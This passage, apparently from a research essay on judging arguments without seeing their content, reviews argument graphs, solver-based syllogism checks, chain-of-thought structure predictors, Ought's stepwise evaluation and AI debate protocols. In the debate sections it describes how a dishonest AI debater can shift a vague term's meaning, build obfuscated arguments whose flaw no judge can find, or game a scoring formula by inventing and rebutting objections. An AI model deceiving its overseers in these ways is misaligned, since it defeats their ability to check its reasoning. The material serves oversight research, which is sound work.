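*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs that contain support as well as attack. It evaluates them with a fixed formula, while some other programs learn from examples which structures good arguments tend to have. Several language models acting as experts each propose an answer to a question, then write arguments for and against the answers, up to three levels deep. Another language model reads each argument and gives it a starting strength between 0 and 1. The formula then adjusts these strengths, beginning with the outermost arguments and ending with the answers. ARGORA selects the answer with the highest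 final strength.

The default formula, known as DF-QuAD, first combines an argument's supporters. If their final strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on, the total support is S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the total attack K comes from the attackers in the same way. An argument with starting strength w then ends up with

- w + (1 − w)(S − K) if support is greater than attack, and
- w − w(K − S) otherwise.

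The table below applies this to the bridge dispute, with the passenger survey added as support for a. The starting strengths are invented. The second reader differs from the first only in being sceptical of the two arguments that help the bus line.

| Argument | First reader: start | First reader: final | Sceptical reader: start | Sceptical reader: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: the other bridge was closed (attacks b) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
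| b: drivers switched bridges (attacks a) | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Survey: passengers used to drive (supports a) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| a: the bus line cut traffic | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The formula is the same for every topic, but the result for the bus line still depends on who set the starting strengths. If the sceptical reader's doubts come from disliking bus lines, the final score will reflect that dislike.

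A program can also remove a link and measure what changes, without reading the arguments. With the first reader's numbers, removing c's attack on b returns b to 0.70 and lowers a from 0.73 to 0.45. ARGORA reports changes like these to show which arguments decided the outcome. An overseer could use these changes to choose the few arguments that most need careful reading.

Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA on seven sets of questions with GPT-4o-mini, a small, now dated model. They compared it with a majority vote of three answers from the same model, given a similar prompt. Before any corrections from an outside judge, ARGORA did better on five sets, equally well on one and 0.9 points worse on the other. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.2%.

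To isolate the formula's effect, the researchers checked how often it replaced the answer with the highest starting strength. On six of the seven sets, it corrected more answers than it spoiled. So a calculation that uses only numbers and links can improve on a reader's first impressions. The tests measured whether ARGORA reached the right answer, not whether it treated both sides fairly.

ARGORA also relies on content elsewhere. Two supporting arguments with a strength of 0.6 give a total support of 0.84, so an expert could strengthen a case by repeating a point in different words. To prevent this, ARGORA compares the texts and drops arguments that are too similar. It also has a language model choose an answer after reading the arguments, but not the graph. If the model is confident enough in a different answer, ARGORA looks for a single link whose removal would make that answer win, and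 may then adopt that answer. With the default formula, this changed accuracy by half a percentage point at most.

### The translator still reads the text

The main objection to all these methods is that they move bias and error from the judge to whoever translates the argument. Muhamad and colleagues' own illustration of their procedure, in which A stands for "animal", B for "feline" and C for "cats", shows how a translation can go wrong.

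| | Original | Symbolic version | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Some housecats enjoy chasing mice. | All B are A. | All felines are animals. |
| Premise 2 | Any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline. | All C are A. | All cats are animals. |
| Conclusion | All cats are animals. | All C are B. | All cats are felines. |

The symbolic version omits the mice, changes "some" to "all", and turns the original conclusion into a premise. Both versions are invalid, so someone who checked only the verdict would find nothing wrong. The mistake was probably made in writing the paper, since a system that regularly made such mistakes could not have scored 100%. But a judge who saw only the symbolic column could not notice the error.

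Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested a system whose translator often makes mistakes. A language model, usually Llama 4 Maverick, extracts the structure of each syllogism. A program called a solver then searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the argument is valid. They compared this system, on all 960 training syllogisms, with a majority vote of five language-model judges that read the text.

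| Accuracy | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five judges | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Translation and solver | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Vote, with the solver breaking close ties | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% |

The solver rejected almost half of the valid arguments, although it made no mistakes with the formulas it received. The translator took "There are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of glass, and in another case it treated "class of birds" as a different category from "birds". Such errors usually make valid arguments look invalid by breaking the chain between premises and conclusion. They seldom make an invalid argument look valid, because a random mistake is unlikely to create a working chain. A content-blind check with a careless translator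 will therefore tend to be too strict.

Overall, translating arguments and checking them with a solver gave the right answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the vote. By the break-even calculation, this abstraction removed far too much for blinding to be worthwhile. The method's content-effect score was 26.28, but almost all of that came from its tendency to answer "invalid". Believability changed its accuracy by only 3.4 points on valid arguments and 0.8 on invalid ones.

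The solver was more useful as a second opinion. Akinfaderin and Diallo used its verdict only when the judges split three to two, which happened 76 times. It overturned 30 of those verdicts, 19 correctly, and raised overall accuracy to 94.3%. The largest gain was on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where belief bias does the most harm. In all 11 wrong reversals, the solver rejected a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. That may be chance, or absurd sentences may be harder to translate, in which case content would still be affecting the verdict.

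A translator can also decide whether an argument passes by choosing which phrases get the same letter. In one of Muhamad and colleagues' Spanish examples, one premise is that every *vegetal* is edible and another is that carrots are a *verdura*. Both words can mean "vegetable", and the system used *verdura* for both, which made the argument valid although its official label was "invalid". In a French example, "dog" and "canine" had both become *chien*, so the premise that every dog is a canine turned into "every *chien* is a *chien*" and the program rejected a valid argument. The translator of the bus-line argument faced the same choice with car counts and car traffic. A translator can merge two terms to help an argument succeed or split them to make it fail. Either choice may look reasonable, and judging it requires reading the words.

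One possible safeguard is to show the translator less of the argument. Kartáč and colleagues showed their model one sentence at a time, along with the names it had already given to earlier terms, so that the whole argument would not influence its translation. Accuracy was 95.83%, compared with 95.81% when the model translated everything at once, and the content-effect scores were 2.28 and 2.14 respectively. The safeguard made no visible difference, perhaps because translating simple sentences gives a model little opportunity to favour a conclusion. It would have far more opportunity when translating a long political argument.

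Someone could also test a translator for bias directly by swapping the terms in an argument, as in the cigarette example, and checking that the symbolic version stays the same. A translator that produced a valid form for the believable version and an invalid form for the unbelievable one would be showing bias. This test works best for syllogisms. Swapping "bus line" and "car traffic" in the bus-line argument would produce nonsense, which a translator might reasonably handle differently.

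### Do real disagreements fit on a map?

Even an honest and careful translator may find that an argument has no structure worth translating. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Scott Alexander explains why he turns down requests to fund argument maps, diagrams that divide a debate into premises and conclusions. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, it does not follow that lockdowns are bad. That conclusion also depends on how large the harm was, what other harms and benefits there were, and how to weigh them. Someone might also oppose lockdowns on civil rights grounds, whatever the balance of harms and benefits.

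Alexander thinks adding more boxes to the map does not solve this, because the map presents the conclusion as a matter of logic when it should be a matter of probability. He also argues that disagreements seldom depend on a false fact or an identifiable fallacy. When people do rely on a false fact, they can usually drop it and defend their position on other grounds. He recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest it came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for very rapid progress, while others distrust such arguments and expect slow change, and neither side had made an error that a map could mark.

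If Alexander is right, a content-blind judge would often miss the real disagreement. The lockdown argument could pass every check of its form while people still disagreed about how much each harm matters. Starting strengths like ARGORA's partly answer this objection because they allow for degrees. But assigning them requires the model to weigh an economic loss against a civil right, which is what the debate was about.

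Some of his objections apply only to tools for people. He doubts that anyone who argues online wants to do it more slowly and in more detail, but developers could require an AI to write its arguments as a network. Some subjects also suit the method much better than lockdowns do. To argue that a program never divides by zero, someone can list every line with a division and show that each divisor isn't zero. The premises are either true or false, and nobody has to weigh them against each other. Barstad accepts a restriction of this kind for his own proposal. A blind judge might still be able to check parts of a debate about lockdowns, such as the calculation behind an estimate of lost income, but people who know the subject would have to weigh the rest.

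## How much of an argument's quality shows in its structure alone?

Once letters or a diagram have replaced an argument's content, it can look exactly like another argument for the opposite conclusion. The bus-line argument has a mirror image of this kind:

- P1: Car counts at the bridge rose 12% in the year after a bus line opened.
- P2: No other likely cause changed that year.
- P3: A rise that follows a change, with no other likely cause, is probably due to that change.
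- Conclusion: The bus line increased car traffic.

The counts can't have both risen and fallen, so at most one of the two arguments is sound. To hide which side an argument takes, an abstraction function has to remove the direction of the change as well as the subject. Both arguments then begin "M changed by 12% in the year after E" and end "E changed M".

### The limit in principle

Let x be the original argument and x′ its mirror image, and suppose that T(x) = T(x′). No score-function f can then prefer either argument, for a simple reason:

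1. The judge sees only what T produces, so x gets the score f(T(x)) and x′ gets f(T(x′)).
2. T(x) and T(x′) are the same, so the scores are the same.

This is true no matter how sophisticated f is. Any preference between the two arguments has to come from someone who saw the premises. In Barstad's proposal, it comes from the predicted reviewers.

A similar limit applies to whole collections of arguments. A judge who is perfectly blind to which side each argument takes can't favour the better side on average. Suppose half of the arguments about the bus line say that it cut traffic, half say that it didn't, and T has no leakage. Each output of T then comes equally often from either side, so both sides get the same average score however the judge scores those outputs.

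### Faults that remain visible

Arguments with different structures can still get different scores. A program can test whether a step is valid, as rule-based syllogism checkers do. It can find a gap when the conclusion contains a letter that appears in none of the premises. It can also detect circular reasoning by following the arrows. For example, the arrows form a loop if someone trusts a traffic counter because it recorded a fall in traffic, and believes traffic fell because the counter recorded it.

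A program can also delete each premise in turn and check whether the conclusion keeps any support. If deleting one premise removes all support, an overseer knows to check that premise first. This dependence is not always a fault, since many good proofs have it.

The value of structural checks depends on how many bad arguments have structural faults. A careful deceiver can write a valid argument with no gaps or circular reasoning but one false premise. Researchers have mostly measured the value of structure on the reasoning that language models write when they answer exam questions, which is easier to score.

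### Predicting exam answers from the shape of the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turned these texts into graphs and trained a program to predict from the graph whether the final answer was correct. Their system, CoT2Graph, has four stages:

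1. A simple program cuts the text into steps at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Wait". One model's chains had 62 steps on average.
2. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the problem and each pair of steps. It labels the link from the earlier step to the later one as inference, background information, observation, reflection on the reasoning itself, repetition or no relation, and rates the link's strength from 0 to 10.
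3. The system merges steps that repeat each other.
4. A graph neural network, a program that passes information along the links of a graph, predicts whether the answer is correct. It receives each step's position and number of links, and each link's type and strength, but none of the text.

The researchers tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They compared it with a predictor that uses only the length of the reasoning and with LCoT2Tree, an earlier system from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

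| Model that wrote the reasoning | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

Structure predicts correctness only 3 to 8 points better than length does. The percentages may also overstate how well the method works, because correct and incorrect answers were not equally common. On macro F1, which gives both outcomes equal weight, CoT2Graph scored 62.0, 58.2 and 51.5 for the three models, while a coin flip would score about 50. The patterns did not always hold across models. A predictor trained on MiMo's graphs scored 60.7 on the 7B DeepSeek model's graphs, but one trained on the DeepSeek graphs scored only 50.0 on MiMo's.

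LCoT2Tree works in a similar way but produces a tree. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the main steps in the chain of thought. It then labels each passage as continuing the previous one, exploring an alternative, backtracking or verifying. A passage that goes deeper than the one before becomes its child in the tree, and a passage that returns to an earlier step starts a new branch. Jiang and colleagues tested the trees on five models and four sets of questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. On average, the trees predicted correctness 5.6 points better than length did. The gain ranged from almost zero for one model's programming answers to 15 points for another model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects.

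### Bad reasoning or hard questions?

A predictor could do well in these tests by recognising hard questions. If a model writes long, tangled chains on hard questions and also gets more of them wrong, tangled chains will predict errors even if the tangling doesn't cause them. The risk is greater for LCoT2Tree because its data include up to 16 answers to the same programming problem. Jiang and colleagues apparently split the data between training and testing by answer rather than by problem, so the predictor may have learned which trees go with hard problems.

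Comparing several answers to one question avoids this, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them. Banfi and colleagues had the 7B DeepSeek model answer each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions five times, then used the graphs to choose one answer per question. The chosen answer was correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average answer and 68.3% for always picking a correct answer when there was one. Choosing by graph achieved 45% of the possible gain. Two reward models, which are trained to score answers and were given the text, reached 47.1% and 50.8%.

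That result is the best evidence that the shape of reasoning reflects its quality and not just the difficulty of the question. But the test was small. Training used 70% of the questions, so the lead of 2.9 points over the best method without a graph amounts to about five test questions.

A similar experiment by Jiang and colleagues is less encouraging. For one model, on hard mathematics problems with ten answers each, choosing the answer with the highest-scoring tree was right 66.0% of the time, while choosing the most common answer was right 80.4%. Weighting the votes by the trees' scores raised this to 82.5%. For a second model, the weighting made no difference.

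The predictors seem to respond to a few general habits of reasoning. For correct answers, CoT2Graph's prediction depended most on the first fifth or quarter of the chain, where the model usually plans its approach. For incorrect answers, it depended more on steps in the middle that combine many earlier lines of thought. Jiang and colleagues found that both too much and too little branching were associated with errors. These are only correlations, so an AI rewarded for well-structured reasoning might learn to add a plan and split up crowded steps without reasoning any better.

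Jiang and colleagues also expect structure to become less informative as models write more orderly reasoning. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, whose mistakes may be less visible in the structure of their reasoning.

### Redundant steps and false steps

Banfi and colleagues also tested whether a graph shows which steps are bad. GPT-5 Mini was given the correct solution and labelled each step as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, and separately as correct, partly wrong or false. A program given only the graph then tried to reproduce these labels.

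| Type of step | Share the program identified |
|---|---|
| Relevant | 65.2% |
| Redundant | 66.5% |
| Partly wrong | 7.0% |
| False | 7.9% |

Redundancy is a relation between steps, so it can show in the links between them. A calculation error is usually inside a single step, so it may not show there. A step that multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 48 can have the same place in the graph as one that gets 42, just as the bus-line argument and its mirror image have the same form. A judge who saw only the structure might notice that an argument counted the same fall in traffic twice, but not that the traffic counter was broken.

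Both results are less clear than they look. Almost every step was either relevant or redundant, so a coin flip would have identified about half of each. And a program may label nearly every step correct when its confidence about errors is low, which would hide a weak signal. Such a signal does seem to exist, since false steps were about 7 percentage points more likely than correct ones to appear before the steps they depended on.

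Structure also doesn't reliably predict whether an answer is correct. Jiang and colleagues found well-structured chains of reasoning that failed because the model had misread the problem or miscalculated, and badly structured ones that reached the right answer by guessing or by trying every possibility.

### The graph comes from a model that read the text

The predictor in CoT2Graph is content-blind, but the whole system is not, because Llama reads every step to label the links. Banfi and colleagues measured how much the labels matter for the 7B DeepSeek model by changing what the predictor received.

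| Information given to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length only | 65.9% |
| Graph with link strengths but no link types | 66.1% |
| Full graph without the "inference" label | 63.0% |
| Averages of the step and link information, without the connections | 68.4% |
| Full graph | 70.5% |
| Full graph plus a numerical summary of each step's text | 64.8% |

Without the link types, the graph was hardly more useful than the length of the text. The most useful label was "inference", which means that Llama classified the later step as following directly from the earlier one. So the blind predictor relied on another judge's labels for whether each step followed. Accuracy varied by 2 to 5 points between random divisions of the data, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

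Llama's labels were fairly good, matching the majority of three annotators (two people and a Claude model) on 85% of a sample of 95 links. But these were science questions, on which Llama had little reason to favour one answer, so the result is weak evidence of how fairly it would label a political argument.

Content may still matter, even though adding the text lowered accuracy. The predictor had only 445 graphs to learn from, and the text added many more numbers for each step, so the predictor could easily have learned accidental patterns. It was also far too small a program to evaluate the science, whereas a reader who can solve the problem can check the answer directly.

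### Arguments without an answer key

The arguments that most need a fair judge often concern questions on which people disagree, unlike exam questions, which have correct answers. An early study of such arguments, by Wachsmuth et al., found little value in structure. It used 304 debate-website posts that three experts had scored from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions of quality, such as clarity, relevance and sufficiency. A program learned from posts on 15 topics and then scored posts on a sixteenth, so it could not have learned which words good arguments on that topic contained.

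The program's average error for overall quality was 0.37, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the average score. It did best at judging whether the premises were sufficient for the conclusion, where the error fell from 0.39 to 0.30. It did not significantly beat guessing the average on clarity, credibility or emotional appeal. Predictions based on signs of structure, such as numbered points and opening words, had an error of 0.46, no better than guessing the average, while predictions based on length alone had an error of 0.36.

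Those signs of structure were much cruder than a graph. Length was a strong predictor in all three studies, but the direction of the relationship varied. The experts preferred longer posts, while Jiang and colleagues found that very long chains of thought on mathematics problems were more often wrong.

*Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) applied full argument graphs to 500 discussions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and say if a reply has changed their mind. The discussions covered health, migration, climate and European integration, and in half of them the original poster had changed their mind. A language model extracted the claims and labelled which ones supported or attacked others. A formula then passed strengths through the graph to the original opinion, much as ARGORA does.

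The researchers tried several ways of setting the starting strengths, such as giving every claim the same strength, using its position in the graph, or using a trained model's rating of its relevance. In 56% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, the best version rated a discussion that changed the poster's mind as more persuasive than one that didn't. Two language models that judged persuasiveness directly did no better than chance. But people sometimes change their minds for bad reasons or ignore good ones, so the study measures persuasion more than argument quality.

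Structure may be better at making judges consistent. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank the arguments in AI-written debates. The models' rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.34 in one type of debate and 0.31 in the other. When the researchers then asked each model how strongly each argument attacked every other, and calculated the ranking from those numbers alone, the correlations rose to 0.62 and 0.63. When they told the models to consider only whether each attack had been answered, the correlation was 0.39 in the first type of debate but fell to 0.06 in the second.

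Some of the improvement may come from asking more questions. A debate with 40 arguments has 1,560 ordered pairs, and random errors in that many answers tend to cancel out. The rankings also had little relation to how convincing people found the arguments. Misra and colleagues present this as a difference between persuasiveness and what they call structural sufficiency, which an argument has if every attack on it is answered somewhere in the debate.

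Their formula can reward an argument for having been attacked. It gives each argument the strength

(1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack),

where "attack" adds up the strengths of its attackers and "defence" adds up those of the arguments that attack the attackers, both weighted by how strong the attacks are. Suppose that the claim that drivers switched bridges attacks the bus-line argument at full strength, and the claim that the other bridge was closed attacks that claim at full strength. The closed-bridge claim has a strength of 1 and the switching claim 0.5. The bus-line argument gets (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07, although it would have had only 1 if nobody had attacked it. An AI could therefore raise its score by inventing an objection and answering it.

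### Judges that read the text

Sometimes a small difference in content decides whether an argument is any good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains hand-rated critiques of short texts on philosophy, AI safety, politics and other subjects. In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

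One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique objects that the *second* premise makes a moral claim, since it says that her moral beliefs are true. The same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. The critiques' main claims differ only in which premise they criticise, though the second critique also explains its objection. But reading the text does not guarantee the right verdict, as the language model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

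Training on expert ratings can reduce such mistakes. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict experts' ratings of critiques. They measured how often it ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the experts had rated very differently. In one test, this weighted error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 with longer training. Before training, the judge scored 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI and 10% of those written by people at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high.

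The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not just memorised their style. But a reworded critique usually keeps its structure, so this test can't show how much the judge relies on structure and how much on content. The researchers also expect a model trained to score well with this judge to exploit its weaknesses.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the collection, with 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on the index is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts do not agree perfectly, the highest score a model could realistically reach is about 85. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below that.

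The human ratings also suggest that people can sometimes judge an argument separately from its conclusion without blinding. In a test with 52 critiques, four to six raters worked independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They came to largely agree about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views of its conclusion. This took far more effort than most judges can spend, and it did not always work. The raters continued to disagree about how intuitive one example was, and Cooper and colleagues note that such intuitions often correlate with a person's view of the conclusion.

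Nobody appears to have tested how well a judge can assess these critiques from their structure alone. Such a test would measure how much accuracy a judge loses on contested questions when the content is removed, which is needed for the break-even calculation.

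## Can reviewers who see one step at a time catch a bad argument?

Letters and diagrams hide an argument's conclusion, but they also stop the judge from checking its premises. Stepwise evaluation, which researchers usually call factored evaluation, keeps the argument in plain language but shows each reviewer only one step. For the bus-line argument, one reviewer would check the car counts, another would look for other causes of the fall, and a third would judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Only the third has to see the conclusion, although the others may be able to guess it. Barstad's proposal uses this method, mostly with programs that predict what reviewers would say.

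### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In January 2020, the research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a test of the method on claims about film reviews that the judges had not read. A staff member, called the expert, read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert placed supporting subclaims below this root claim, and short quotations from the review below each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

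Judges who received a subclaim saw the quotations for and against it and said how likely it was to be true. Those who received the top step saw the root claim and the subclaims, and said how likely the root claim would be if all the subclaims were true.

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers by taking a percentile, such as the 25th, which gives more weight to sceptical judges. A step passed if the result was above a set threshold, and a single failed step was enough to reject the root claim.

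The 49 complete claim trees had 207 steps. The root claim was visible only in the top step of each tree, so it was hidden in the other 158. Ought also asked some judges to rate the root claim with no evidence and others to rate it with only a few quotations for and against, so all of these judges saw it.

| What the judges received | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
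| Root claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Root claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim tree, one step at a time | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the answers. With three other settings, the accuracy for claim trees was 67%, 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that adding subclaims helped.

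The experiment provides little evidence about bias, because the judges had no strong opinions to begin with. When they saw only the root claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. No group read a whole claim tree, so the results also don't show how much dividing up the arguments reduced accuracy, a figure required for the break-even calculation.

### Where the judges went wrong

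To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

Some errors came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". He meant that they were immature adults, and one of them had a college degree. But the clues that they were adults were too scattered through his review to fit within the 200-character limit on rebuttals.

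In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One root claim was that Ebert was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited the film was spreading. Nothing in them showed that the politics were what he wanted people to see, and in fact he cared about the film's artistic view of history. This gap was in the top step, where judges could see the root claim, so hiding the conclusion did not cause the mistake. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations.

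Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve wrongful rejections. Other true claims relied on evidence that is hard to quote. For example, a paragraph can show that a critic liked a film even if no single sentence does.

### How errors add up

Ought's claim trees had about four steps each. In a longer argument, small doubts accumulate. Barstad's scoring method gives 100 independent steps only a 37% chance of all being right, even if each is 99% likely to be right. A rule that compares each step with a threshold misses this accumulation. Five independent steps that are each 60% likely to be right would all pass a 50% threshold, although the chance that all five are right is only 8%.

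The reviewers' own mistakes also add up. Suppose they wrongly reject 1% of good steps and wrongly accept 30% of flawed ones, and that rejecting one step means rejecting the whole argument.

| Length of argument and reviewers per step | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one flawed step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, one reviewer | 95% | 29% |
| 20 steps, one reviewer | 82% | 25% |
| 100 steps, one reviewer | 37% | 11% |
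| 100 steps, majority of three reviewers | 97% | 21% |

With one reviewer per step, nearly two thirds of sound 100-step arguments fail review. Using three reviewers per step largely solves this, but only if they make mistakes independently. If most people misread a step in the same way, adding reviewers does not help.

A flawed step also doesn't prove that the conclusion is false. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that language models reached correct answers to recent mathematics olympiad problems through nonsensical steps. Stepwise evaluation would rightly reject those arguments, but anyone who inferred that the answers were wrong would be mistaken.

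### Words that change meaning between steps

A term can change meaning between two steps that each look fine. One reviewer might confirm that "traffic fell by 12%", taking "traffic" to mean cars on the bridge. Another might agree that if traffic fell, the town needs fewer parking spaces, taking the word to mean cars in the town. Both reviewers are right, but the argument fails, and only someone who reads both steps can see why.

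In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in experiments from 2020, in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters could make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' remedy withholds information from the arguer rather than the judge. For AI debaters, it is to save a copy of the AI whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it can't adapt its answer. With human debaters, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

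True claims can also mislead when taken together. To address this, Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer the claims support as a group. The judge of that question has to see the answer and all the claims offered for it at that level, as the judges of Ought's top steps did.

### Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano could not fix another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often write an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

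A simple example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers would take far too long. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any factors by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest opponent can't tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with many intervals, in which the debater claims of each one that it contains no factor. Each claim is very likely to be true, so a careful reviewer who saw only one would rate it highly.

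The same trick works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The mistake is in the first line if A is false and in the second if A is true. The debater can split each line again in the same way. For example, they can defend A by picking another uncertain statement B and claiming, first, that B implies A and, second, that if B implies A, then A is true. Splitting both lines gives four claims, only one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a reviewer who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

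The debater looks for relevant subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong. After enough of these, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false assumptions that make the answer easy to support.

Reviewers who check every step can defeat an obfuscated argument if they recognise the false step when they reach it. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough computing power could have the debaters write out their full arguments, then have a program trained to imitate a human reviewer check every line. Obfuscated arguments are most dangerous when they are too long for that or when the difference at each step is too small to judge. Two honest physics arguments that they had only partly written out already contained about 30 claims each. The two sides disagreed most about a claim that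 one considered almost certain and the other 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident.

A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject many honest ones. An expert may sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy but be unable to justify this to a judge, because that sense comes from years of solving similar problems. It is unclear how common such arguments would be in practice. The researchers constructed their own examples and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in them.

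### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends a claim, and another, the estimator, only assigns a probability that each part is true.

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives it a probability.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
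3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with more points at stake.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the prover gains or loses points depending on how far the estimator was from that verdict.

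The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these rounds. The prover also gets a bonus that is larger, on average, when the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover claims that a number has no factors and divides the possible range into ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator gives the overall claim a probability of zero and each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. It also gives a probability of one to exactly one interval containing a factor. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing on average by challenging them unless it knows where the factor is. If it picks an interval at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time.

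An honest prover whose argument meets certain conditions can expect a positive score against any estimator. Against a prover that always lies, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the average score close to zero. Training an AI to score well should therefore favour honesty. However, the limit on a lying prover's score holds on average across many questions, so individual false claims may still succeed. The computing power the estimator needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each step.

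The guarantees require the prover to know the answers to its own subclaims, and the estimator to know roughly what the prover knows. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says that a much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

The most restrictive condition is stability. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the main verdict changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

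| Argument | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies support a claim, and the majority decides | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support a claim, and the majority decides | 50 |
| A chain of 100 steps, all of which must hold | 100 |

If two thirds of the studies are favourable, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a 1% chance of error in each study leads to at most a 4% chance of a wrong verdict. In the 100-step chain, a single error is enough to make the verdict wrong, and a 1% chance of error in each step makes a wrong verdict certain in the worst case.

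Arguments in which every step must hold, including most mathematical proofs, are therefore the hardest to use. The protocol rejects honest arguments of this kind if they are too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts. In a comment on the 2025 announcement, Barnes said the protocol does not solve the examples from her earlier experiments. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. A July 2026 version corrects the error.

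### A simpler protocol and a limit

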